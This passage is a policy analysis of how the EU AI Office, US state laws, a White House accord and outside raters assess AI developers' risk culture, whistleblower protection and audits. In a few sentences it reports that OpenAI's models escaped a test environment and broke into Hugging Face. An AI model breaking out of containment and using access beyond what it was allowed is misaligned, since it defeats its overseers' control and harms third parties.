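The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts this period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. For continuing conduct, the period begins only when the conduct ends. This would help the Commission in a case about culture, where it may be hard to say when the problem began. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings. This requires a prima facie finding of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. Evidence about culture alone would be very unlikely to meet that test.

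### Interviews, site visits and outside experts

When the AI Office supervises a company as the provider of a general-purpose model, it cannot enter the company's offices or compel staff to give interviews. Neither Articles 91 to 93 nor the Commission's regulation gives it these powers.

The regulation's access provisions are broad, but they cover only the model. The Commission may demand all the access to the model that employees have, including to its weights, and may require the developer to turn off logs that would show what the evaluators did. These provisions don't give evaluators the right to question staff, for example to ask an engineer whether she felt able to object to a release date.

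The Commission can appoint independent experts under Article 92, but only to evaluate models. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. It could presumably also hire an organisational psychologist to help interpret documents it had already obtained, but the psychologist would have no right of access to the company.

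The rules for AI systems suggest that lawmakers knew how to grant wider powers. An AI system is a product, such as a chatbot, that uses a model. *Article 75*, as worded before the 2026 amendments, has the AI Office supervise a system if the same company developed both the system and the model. A provision added in 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*, lets AI Office officials inspect companies that provide such systems.

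| Power | Over providers of general-purpose models | Over providers of AI systems built on their own models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request information | Yes | Yes |
| Technical access | Yes, up to the level employees have | Yes, with explanations |
| Enter premises | No | Yes, within the EU |
| Question staff | No | Yes, during an inspection |
| Appoint outside experts | Yes, to evaluate models | Yes, including auditors, to help monitor compliance |

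The AI Office might learn something about the risk culture of a model's developer while inspecting a chatbot built on the model. It may use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, which also contains the rules on models. However, officials must tell the company the subject of the inspection and ask only about that subject. They can enter only premises in the EU, and the largest American developers do most of their research elsewhere. The procedural rules for enforcement against AI systems were still in draft in November 2026, when Uuk and Andrš commented on them in the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*.

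The AI Office can still ask a model developer for voluntary interviews. Agreeing would be a small sign of openness, but the developer would probably choose who took part.

### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, reports that the Office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their duties under Article 55, which the Safety and Security chapter covers.

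Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the Commission's questions to AI developers in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers protect their models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give to outside evaluators, how they take outside safety recommendations into account, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

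Virkkunen did not name the companies that had received the requests, but confirmed that they included some developers of the "most advanced" models. She said the Commission had not written to every provider because it had been in close dialogue with some of them for months. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether they had received a request.

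Neither account mentions risk culture. The question about outside recommendations comes closest to it, because a company that ignores advice from outsiders may well ignore its own staff too. Security was an understandable priority a few weeks after a series of incidents at leading AI companies, including one in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Companies must answer formal requests. However, the Commission would have to send a second request before it could fine a company for not replying, according to Euractiv.

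### No outside assessor of culture is required

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires developers to have independent external evaluators test a model, unless it is similar to or safer than one already known to be safe, or unless the developer has searched properly and found nobody qualified. These evaluators need expertise in the particular risk and experience in testing models, but they don't need to know anything about organisations. Appendix 4.5 also requires outside security reviews if the developer's own expertise is inadequate.

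The wording on governance is much weaker. Measure 8.1 requires assurance, but internal auditors can provide it, and the measure calls for external assurance only "as appropriate". It also lists external assurance providers among those who may share responsibility for risk, but only "if available". A developer can therefore conclude that external assurance is unnecessary and still follow the Code, though the AI Office could dispute this for a large company with very risky models.

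Even a developer that hires an outside auditor does not have to ask for a review of culture. The assurance covers whether the company's risk processes are adequate, which could include its work on culture or be limited to its testing procedures. The Code's definition of "independent external" rules out any financial dependence on the developer, but Measure 8.1 uses only the word "external", so a firm that earns large consulting fees from the developer might still qualify.

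The auditor reports to the company's board or another independent body. Developers must include any available reports from model evaluators and security reviewers in the Model Report, as far as confidentiality allows, but the Code has no such rule for assurance reports. The AI Office would have to request an assurance report, and might not know that it existed.

### The whistleblower channel

The whistleblower tool gives the AI Office a source of evidence that the company does not control. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes it as a secure and confidential way for people who work with AI providers to report possible breaches at those providers. The AI Office has also opened a complaints tool for the public and a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models.

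The tool could make the information powers much more effective. Suppose the tester in the earlier example sent the AI Office the date and subject of the warning that her manager had set aside. Officials could then request the record of that warning instead of asking general questions about the company's culture. The company would have to produce the record, explain its absence or risk a fine for a misleading answer. A single report would not show that the whole company had a poor culture, but several from different teams would be hard to dismiss.

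The tool also provides limited evidence of culture. People use it to report possible breaches of the AI Act, but a manager does not breach the Act by showing impatience whenever somebody raises a risk. Like public resignations, the reports come from a self-selected group. A lack of reports is as hard to interpret as an unused internal reporting channel.

People who give the Commission information could also be identified. If the Commission issues preliminary findings, the developer receives the documents they mention, with confidential parts removed. A few named outside lawyers and experts working for the developer can normally read the unredacted file, though they are not allowed to pass on what they learn. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document if disclosure would do too much harm to whoever supplied it. The regulation has no separate rule for whistleblowers, and in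 a team of a dozen people even a redacted account might identify its author. In its comments on the parallel draft for AI systems, the Future of Life Institute asked for stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information.

### Staffing and criticism of the AI Office

The AI Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In late September, the New York Times reported that the AI safety unit had about 40 (cited in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). In 2025, the chairs who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter had called for 100 people in the safety unit and 200 to implement the Act as a whole.

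If the chairs were right to expect 5 to 15 developers with systemic-risk duties, 36 people works out to about two to seven per developer. They have to cover evaluations, security, incidents and everything else in the chapter. The chairs' recruitment advice was entirely about technical talent, so the unit may have few people who can interpret a staff survey. Culture will probably be a low priority unless there is an incident or a whistleblower report.

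Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such fast-changing technology. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. According to the New York Times report, limits on staff and budget were to blame, but there was also a legal difficulty, because the Act generally exempts testing before release and OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment.

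Virkkunen has said publicly that the EU will keep enforcing its rules, and she has called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. It sent the August requests within a month of gaining its powers, which partly answers the charge that it has been inactive. In the remarks Uuk reports, Virkkunen did not address staff numbers.

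### Developers that have not signed the Code

A developer that has not signed the Code is subject to the same articles of the AI Act and the same maximum fines. Like every provider of a model with systemic risk, it must also report serious incidents to the AI Office under Article 55. But it does not have to send the framework or the Model Reports that signatories send automatically. The AI Office would have to request comparable information under Article 91, and it cannot hold the company to Measure 8.3. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that such companies may demonstrate compliance with the Act by other appropriate methods.

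It is unclear how closely those methods must resemble the Code. Mätzler infers from the August requests that the AI Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". Taken literally, this would require non-signatories to have some equivalent of Measure 8.3. The Act gives this limited support, because Article 55 requires companies to assess and mitigate systemic risk but does not mention culture. A non-signatory could argue that good tests and strong safeguards are enough. The AI Office could still ask about culture if it suspected that staff were suppressing bad test results, since the company's risk assessment would then be unreliable.

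Signing the code may also reduce scrutiny. *GPAI Code of Practice*, by Muller and Teilhard De Chardin, lists potentially fewer audits and easier information requests among the benefits. Less scrutiny is reasonable for technical duties, which signatories regularly report on. It makes less sense for culture, because the AI Office could look least closely at the companies that have promised to promote a healthy risk culture.

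Both signatories and non-signatories have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act. This deadline matters little for frontier developers because they release new models often.

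## American and British laws, bills and pledges that reach company culture

No American law on frontier AI requires a company to have a healthy risk culture, and Britain has no frontier AI law. But several American texts regulate parts of a company's culture, such as how it may treat employees who report dangers or what auditors tell its board. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

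| Text | Status | Parts of culture it touches | Who checks | If the company fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Reporting channel, retaliation, internal governance | State officials, mostly from company documents | Fines of up to $1 million per violation; retaliation falls under labour law |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Internal governance | State officials | Fines |
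| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Reporting channel, retaliation, internal governance, authority of senior staff | An independent auditor every year, and the attorney general | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House Joint Commitment | Voluntary, signed September 2026 | Internal checks, reporting to the board | An auditor the company hires | No penalty |
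| California's Assure Act | Bill | Depends on the final text | Auditors placed inside companies | The state could halt training in an emergency |
| House of Commons committee report | Recommendations, November 2026 | Whistleblower protection, independent verification | Nobody yet | Nothing yet |

### Protection for employees who report a danger

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the only one of the three state laws already in force. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. It applies to developers that have used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and it sets stricter rules for "large" developers, whose annual revenue is above $500 million (Kodama and Chen, *Frontier AI safety regulations*, METR's guide for staff at AI companies, 2026).

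The law supports a speak-up culture mainly by banning retaliation against "covered employees", the people responsible for assessing or managing risk. These employees may report information to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their boss or a colleague with the authority to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows either a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

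Protecting employees who warn bosses or colleagues is important because most warnings start inside the company. The EU Code's example on retaliation refers to "competent authorities", so it may not cover someone who has only told her manager.

The ban also covers contracts, so a developer can't, for example, use an employment agreement to stop a risk specialist from going to the attorney general. But the list of permitted recipients doesn't include journalists, and the text refers to employees, so it is unclear how much the ban would help a former employee facing terms like those in OpenAI's old exit agreements.

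Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report concerns anonymously, and must send whoever made the report a monthly update on the investigation and the company's response. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use this channel, which is an easier test to meet than reasonable cause. The updates could also help an outside assessor, since they should show how long the company took to handle each report and whether anything changed.

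The main weakness of the whistleblower protections in California's AI law is the narrow definition of who is covered. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Someone who finds a hazard by chance while working on a billing feature, for example, is probably not covered.

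She would still have some protection under an older section of California's labour code, which covers any employee in the state who reports a violation of the law. She would therefore be better protected if she could show that the company broke its own safety framework, which violates SB 53, than if she could show only that the model is dangerous.

Illinois's law similarly creates confidential reporting channels and whistleblower protections, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes its internal reporting duties as stronger than those in the other two states. The act creates no private right to sue. It amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to prohibit retaliation against people who report violations in good faith, according to the official summary in LegiScan's *IL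 SB0315*.

In New York, an employee would probably have to rely on Section 740 of the Labor Law, the state's general whistleblower statute, rather than on the RAISE Act. Section 740 isn't limited to risk staff, and it covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety as well as violations of law.

### When a company's own framework becomes binding

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that fails to do either, makes false statements about catastrophic risk, or doesn't report a safety incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This penalty doesn't cover retaliation, so an employee who suffers it has to rely on labour law.

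A promise about culture could therefore become enforceable if a company put it in its framework. Suppose a framework said that any evaluator may object to a release and will get a written answer from a senior executive before launch. If an executive ignored an objection, the company would have broken its framework, and the state could prove this without defining a healthy culture. In this respect California's law can be stricter than Measure 8.3 of the EU Code, which requires only appropriate measures.

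This also gives the company's lawyers a reason to leave such promises out. SB 53 does not require a section on culture, so a developer that adopted the culture section of METR's template would take on a legal risk in California that a less forthcoming competitor avoids. Developers would probably compromise on a sentence about "encouraging open discussion", which would be very hard to break and would give an assessor very little information.

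California's officials learn about this mainly from the companies. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and large developers must also send it summaries of the risks from their internal use of AI, normally every three months. Neither document would show that an evaluation team was frightened. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while enabling government bodies to verify their claims. The report calls the law "a critical first step" and says that California will need more capacity for evaluation and assessment.

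In September 2026 California's Governor Newsom signed laws that create a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). It is unclear whether a frontier developer has to hire one. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests so, but StateScoop describes organisations that "can assess" AI systems. Hiring one seems more likely to be optional, because three months later legislators proposed a separate bill to put auditors inside AI companies.

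New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments brought it much closer to California's law. Kodama and Chen note two main differences: New York requires a more detailed framework, and it gives developers 72 hours rather than 15 days to report incidents. Under the agreement Hochul announced, a new office in the Department of Financial Services would oversee developers, and the attorney general could seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

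Financial supervisors have more experience assessing culture than most regulators, which makes the choice of department interesting. But the act does not explicitly task the office with assessing culture, and the deadline for reporting incidents does not apply to warnings raised before an incident.

### How far the Illinois audit reaches

Illinois went further than the other two states by requiring an annual independent audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), though Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* gives the date as 7 July. The bill passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a broader shift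 away from relying on documents that developers write about themselves.

The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit requirements begin a year later. Only large developers, again those with revenue above $500 million, need an audit. The attorney general alone can enforce the act.

The audit can cover at least some conduct as well as documents. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks compliance with Section 10, which requires a developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. An auditor could not tell from the framework alone whether the company had implemented it. The framework must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding on a release, and which internal governance practices ensure that it follows its processes. To check these, an auditor would have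 to examine how the company made some of its decisions.

The auditor's report must also include a detailed assessment of internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for them. An auditor can easily check designation from an organisation chart, but empowerment is much more a matter of culture. If the head of safety had objected to three releases and been overruled each time without explanation, an auditor could fairly question whether she was empowered, whatever her job description said. I expect the first auditors to disagree about how much evidence of empowerment they need, since the act doesn't define the term.

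The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary", which covers records but doesn't explicitly include interviews with staff. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking. More importantly for culture, the audit covers only Section 10, while the act deals with employees' reports in a separate section. The auditor therefore has no duty to check whether the company punished someone for speaking up, unless the company's framework promises not to punish people for this.

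Some of the rules on independence are strict. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must disclose conflicts of interest and have experience of working with experts in frontier model safety, but isn't required to have expertise in organisations.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove only trade secrets and material that would endanger security or public safety, and it must describe the kind of material it removed and why. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted copy, but the act does not clearly entitle them to the full report.

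### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the document at length. It calls for four layers of controls and audits:

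1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams running the controls and from the auditors.

The fourth layer matters most for culture. If the people running the controls report directly to a board committee, bad news passes through fewer managers. But the accord, as reported, does not specify who speaks for each team. If the team's head always does, the committee may hear no more about a junior tester's doubts than it did before. The accord also contains nothing on retaliation, pay or promotion.

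The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories accept that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

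The accord originally had no deadlines. The White House published some on 3 December, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by that date, a weaker promise than the others. There is no deadline for auditors to finish any work.

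Critics from the audit industry object that the accord does not say what counts as an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it sets no qualifications, no test of independence and no rules on conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then assess them, or agree to a scope that leaves out the biggest risks. The article discloses that Desai's company sells AI assurance. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN also asks for rules in a Federal News Network commentary, *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), partly to stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

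Both firms would probably benefit from stricter entry requirements, so their preferred remedies deserve some suspicion. Their description of the gap is more credible, because the published wording calls for an "independent external auditor or evaluator" without defining any of those words.

Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" and sees it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could cover auditors. It may be sensible to leave the details open while the field is so new, but the companies are due to hire their auditors before they have published any such standard, and the January deadline concerns technical controls. Companies with large enough revenues will have to meet Illinois's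 stricter rules in 2028 anyway, so they could save themselves trouble by hiring auditors who already qualify.

### Proposals in California and Britain

California's proposed Assure Act would put outside auditors inside AI companies and let state officials stop the training of a model in an emergency, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), a 7 December summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026) reports that the bill would also extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to the development of models.

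Neither account mentions culture, but an auditor who works in the building can notice things that an annual visitor would miss, such as who has stopped coming to launch meetings. Her ability to act on them would depend on whether the bill, which is still moving through the legislature, gives her the right to speak to staff and a remit beyond technical controls.

In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has identified similar gaps but has no power to fill them. Its report *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, lists ten weaknesses in the country's approach to AI safety. Two of them, the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims and insufficient protection for whistleblowers, bear directly on culture. The committee also wants developers to have a statutory duty to prevent harm, which could reach culture indirectly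 if a court or regulator asked whether managers had ignored warnings.

The committee praises the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, but stresses that it "is not a regulator". The institute depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, so it can't insist on seeing a staff survey or even a model before release.

On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. He said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek commitments that include independent checks. Governments normally reply to committee reports within two months, so a formal answer to the ten gaps is due in January 2027.

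### An employee sidelined after a warning

Suppose the tester in the earlier example keeps raising her concern. A week before the launch, she writes to the vice-president that the dangerous-capability results are unreliable. The company launches anyway. A month later, her manager moves her to a documentation project. She keeps her salary and title but no longer attends launch reviews.

If she works in California, SB 53 probably covers her, because her job is to assess risk and she wrote to someone with authority over her. The bigger problem is that she warned that a test was unreliable, which isn't quite the same as showing a specific and substantial danger to the public. Her position would be stronger if the framework required valid tests before release, because her message would then also be evidence of a violation. Citing the relevant part of the framework in her message could help her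 case considerably.

She would also have to show that the move was retaliation. The company could say that the documentation project needed an experienced tester. Since she lost no pay, a court might ask whether the change was serious enough to count as retaliation, and she would want evidence of how it affected her prospects.

The state would not find out unless she told it. She could use the company's anonymous channel, and the company would then have to give her monthly updates, but her colleagues might easily guess who had complained. The company would not face a fine under SB 53 for the transfer itself, but the attorney general could act if the launch had breached the framework.

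In New York, the RAISE Act would do little for an employee who was transferred. It requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours, but a transfer is not a safety incident. The employee would have to rely on the general whistleblower law.

In Illinois she would have protections similar to California's, and from 2028 the company would also have an auditor. The auditor might ask how the company had reviewed its test results before the launch and find her message in the records, which would be relevant to whether the company had followed its framework. Her transfer would probably fall outside the audit, though a good auditor would want to know why the person who raised the most serious objection no longer worked on evaluations. An audit in November would come nine months too late to affect a February launch.

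Under the White House accord, an external auditor could find the weakness in the test, because the weakness concerns whether the company's controls work. The board committee might then hear about it. But nobody would be required to ask what had happened to her, and she could not enforce the accord herself.

An AI developer's employee in London who warned that a launch was dangerous could use Britain's general whistleblowing law, which protects workers who disclose a likely danger to health or safety. An employment tribunal might rule on how the company treated her, but no AI regulator would examine the launch.

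Something like the first half of this story reportedly happened at OpenAI. The New York Times reported that executives had ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of the company's models months before the Hugging Face break-in. Emails seen by the newspaper showed executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The report does not say that anyone was sidelined. SB 53 was already in force when the break-in happened, but the public learned of the warnings from journalists.

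## Rating risk culture from published documents

Outsiders can use public information to rate a company's risk culture without a law or the company's permission. Two non-profits have done this in detail. SaferAI, which specialises in AI risk management, scored only the companies' safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, also used press reports and a questionnaire. The two organisations got nearly opposite results for some companies.

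### How SaferAI scores a framework

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* applies 65 weighted criteria to 12 frameworks. The criteria come from the work of Campos and colleagues, three of whom also worked on this study. Three of them concern culture, and an appendix defines what each one rewards:

- **Tone from the top:** language that makes clear the company is strongly committed to managing the risks of its models.
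- **Risk culture:** a commitment to build a strong risk culture, or components of one, such as risk training, safety drills and continuous updates of the framework.
- **Speak-up culture:** clear whistleblowing procedures and a commitment to a culture in which employees speak up about non-compliance.

These definitions are much narrower than the ideas they are named after. Staff judge the tone from the top partly by whom their leaders promote, but the criterion for it covers only a document's wording. The speak-up criterion concerns non-compliance, so a framework could do well on it without protecting a tester who doubts a result but has no broken rule to report.

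The scale has seven steps. A framework gets 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 10% if it barely acknowledges it and 25% if it shows some early thinking. It gets 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, 75% for substantial detail, 90% for comprehensive detail and 100% for an exemplary treatment. A framework scores lower for saying "we may" than for saying "we will". One researcher scored all the governance criteria, and two others checked the scores for consistency. SaferAI published its reasoning and supporting quotations for every score, so readers can see exactly where they disagree.

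| Company | Tone from the top | Risk culture | Speak-up culture | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% | 90% | 63% |
| xAI | 50% | 50% | 75% | 58% |
| G42 | 50% | 0% | 90% | 47% |
| NVIDIA | 25% | 75% | 10% | 37% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 10% | 75% | 32% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 10% | 25% | 20% |
| Amazon | 50% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 25% | 0% | 12% |
| Magic | 25% | 10% | 0% | 12% |
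| Naver | 25% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Cohere | 10% | 10% | 0% | 7% |
| Meta | 10% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or lower on risk culture. The study's text gives the same count for speak-up culture, but its table of scores shows seven.

The three criteria have equal weight, so Anthropic's average is (50 + 50 + 90) / 3, or 63%. The scale is coarse, so a reader who disagreed with just one score, giving 25% instead of 50%, would get an average eight points lower.

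Culture hardly affects the overall ranking. It makes up 10% of the governance score, which is a quarter of the total, so a perfect culture score adds only 2.5 percentage points. Anthropic's 63% contributes about 1.6 points to its overall score of 34%, the highest of the 12. Readers interested in culture will learn more from the scores on the three criteria than from the overall score.

### The sentences that earned the scores

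NVIDIA got the highest score for risk culture, 75%, for writing that it makes "risk-aware practices" part of the everyday jobs of its technical staff and product managers. Its framework also mentions regular safety drills and interviews with engineering teams about early signs of risk. Someone could at least check later whether the drills and interviews took place. OpenAI's first framework also included safety drills, and SaferAI says the company would have scored higher if it had kept them.

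The evidence behind the two scores of 50% is thinner. Anthropic earned its score for "mandatory periodic infosec training", which teaches people to protect secrets but has little to do with whether they would question a release. xAI earned its score for a line about surveying employees on "important future developments in AI", such as gains in capability. That line appears in a list of things that xAI "may publish", and the survey it describes would collect forecasts. xAI's framework does not mention asking staff whether they feel comfortable raising concerns, as the survey in the EU Code does.

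If that line had scored 10% instead of 50%, xAI's average would be 45%, just behind G42. xAI also says that after a serious incident it may review whether changes to "systemic factors (for example, safety culture)" could have prevented it. That passage is more relevant, but it counted towards a different criterion.

Anthropic's 90% on speak-up culture is easy to understand. Its framework promised an anonymous way to report non-compliance to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the framework, and a route to the board if the complaint was about that officer. It also promised a policy against retaliation. Anthropic was the only company to say it would not use non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. This commitment matters because OpenAI's old exit agreements included such terms.

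The 90% for G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, is more debatable. Its framework describes clearly defined reporting channels, allows anonymous reports and promises to address them promptly. The sentences that the study quotes when discussing this score don't mention retaliation, although the study marks other companies down for leaving it out. SaferAI also discloses that it helped write G42's framework. There is no sign that it favoured G42, which got 0% for risk culture, but someone with no connection to G42 should probably have scored that framework.

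No company got more than 50% for tone. xAI got 50% partly for writing that it "seriously considers safety and security", while Google DeepMind got 10% for a drier statement that its framework complements Google's existing safety practices. The difference may reflect who drafted the documents as much as what the leaders believe. SaferAI advised xAI to explain how senior managers signal the importance of risk in day-to-day work, which would be much more informative.

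### xAI's high score and its critics

xAI's average of 58% is the second highest, and SaferAI lists a "relatively strong overall safety culture" among the company's highlights. Yet in July 2025, researchers at rival companies had publicly criticised xAI's safety practice. That month xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results. SaferAI notes that xAI did this despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results.

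SaferAI scored a version of the framework that xAI published in August, after the criticism, which complicates the comparison. The other changes xAI made suggest that it had not improved in the meantime, although it could have. The August version replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test the company's safeguards. It also left out specific capability thresholds that had appeared in a draft, and Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities.

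The contrast shows that a company can score well on culture after breaking a commitment that was simple to check. It doesn't show that xAI's staff were afraid to speak or that managers ignored them. The critics worked for competitors and could see little of what happened inside the company. Their commercial interest matters less for the missing model card, because anyone could confirm that it was missing. But the card could have been missing for several reasons, including haste or leaders who saw no value in publishing it.

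xAI also did poorly in SaferAI's study as a whole. It scored 16% overall, and its 5% for risk treatment was the lowest of the 12 companies. It got 0% both for having people who can challenge management and for reporting risk to senior management and the board. Employees could report concerns anonymously under xAI's framework, but the framework gave nobody the job of confronting management with them.

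### Written commitments and actual practice

The study concedes that a company may manage risk better than its framework suggests, or may write an impressive framework and not follow it. Without independent audits, it says, outsiders "cannot distinguish between these cases". The study also scored whether a commitment exists, not how good it is, so a company that promises an anonymous hotline gets credit even if the calls go to the head of product.

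SaferAI defends its scores by saying that it chose practices companies ought to document publicly, so a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, describes inadequate risk management. This is a good argument for capability thresholds, which outsiders need to see in advance, but a weaker one for culture. A small company whose engineers argue with the chief executive every week may never have thought to write that down. A large company may leave such practices out of its framework because California can fine it for not following what it publishes there.

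The scores are also becoming outdated. SaferAI assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. The new version removed the company's commitment to pause unilaterally, and Anthropic published its reasons at length. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Meta's Frontier AI Framework, but Meta now refers to an Advanced AI Scaling Framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had also published updates by mid-2026, and that SaferAI last updated its online ratings in July. The culture scores in the table are best read as a record of what companies were willing to write in 2025.

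### How the AI Safety Index treats culture

The index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Its Summer 2026 edition uses evidence collected up to 3 June. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave each company letter grades in the domains they knew about, and the institute averaged them. The experts could weight the indicators as they liked, and their individual grades are confidential. Readers can therefore see all the evidence but not which parts of it decided a grade, whereas SaferAI shows both.

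Culture falls mainly under "Governance and Accountability", which has four indicators. One covers the company's legal structure, and the other three cover how much of its whistleblowing policy is public, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who raised concerns. The governance grade therefore reflects legal structure as well as culture. For example, the evidence on Anthropic includes its public benefit corporation status and the power of a trust to appoint directors.

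The Future of Life Institute judged policies by scoring 29 items from 0 to 10, using international standards and the EU's whistleblower directive as models. It gave a zero where it had no information.

| Company | Whistleblowing policy | Policy quality (out of 10) | Governance grade | Overall grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Published | 5.7 | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | Published | 5.4 | C | C |
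| Google DeepMind | Details given in survey | 5.6 | C- | C |
| Meta | Details given in survey | 4.7 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | None found | 0.0 | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Some rules in code of ethics | 0.5 | D- | D- |
| xAI | Details given in 2025 survey | 1.0 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | None found | 0.0 | F | F |
| Mistral | Says it has one | 0.5 | F | F |

Comparing these results with SaferAI's shows that ratings depend heavily on which documents the rater reads. SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 0% for speak-up culture and xAI 75%. On the institute's measure, Google scored more than five times as high as xAI. Google's rule against retaliation is in its code of conduct, which SaferAI didn't score. xAI earned its 75% with a couple of sentences in its framework, which met few of the institute's 29 items.

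The raters can differ even on details. SaferAI credited Anthropic with a route to the board for complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer. The institute, which assessed a separate, later policy, gave Anthropic zero on whether it has a channel for complaints about senior executives.

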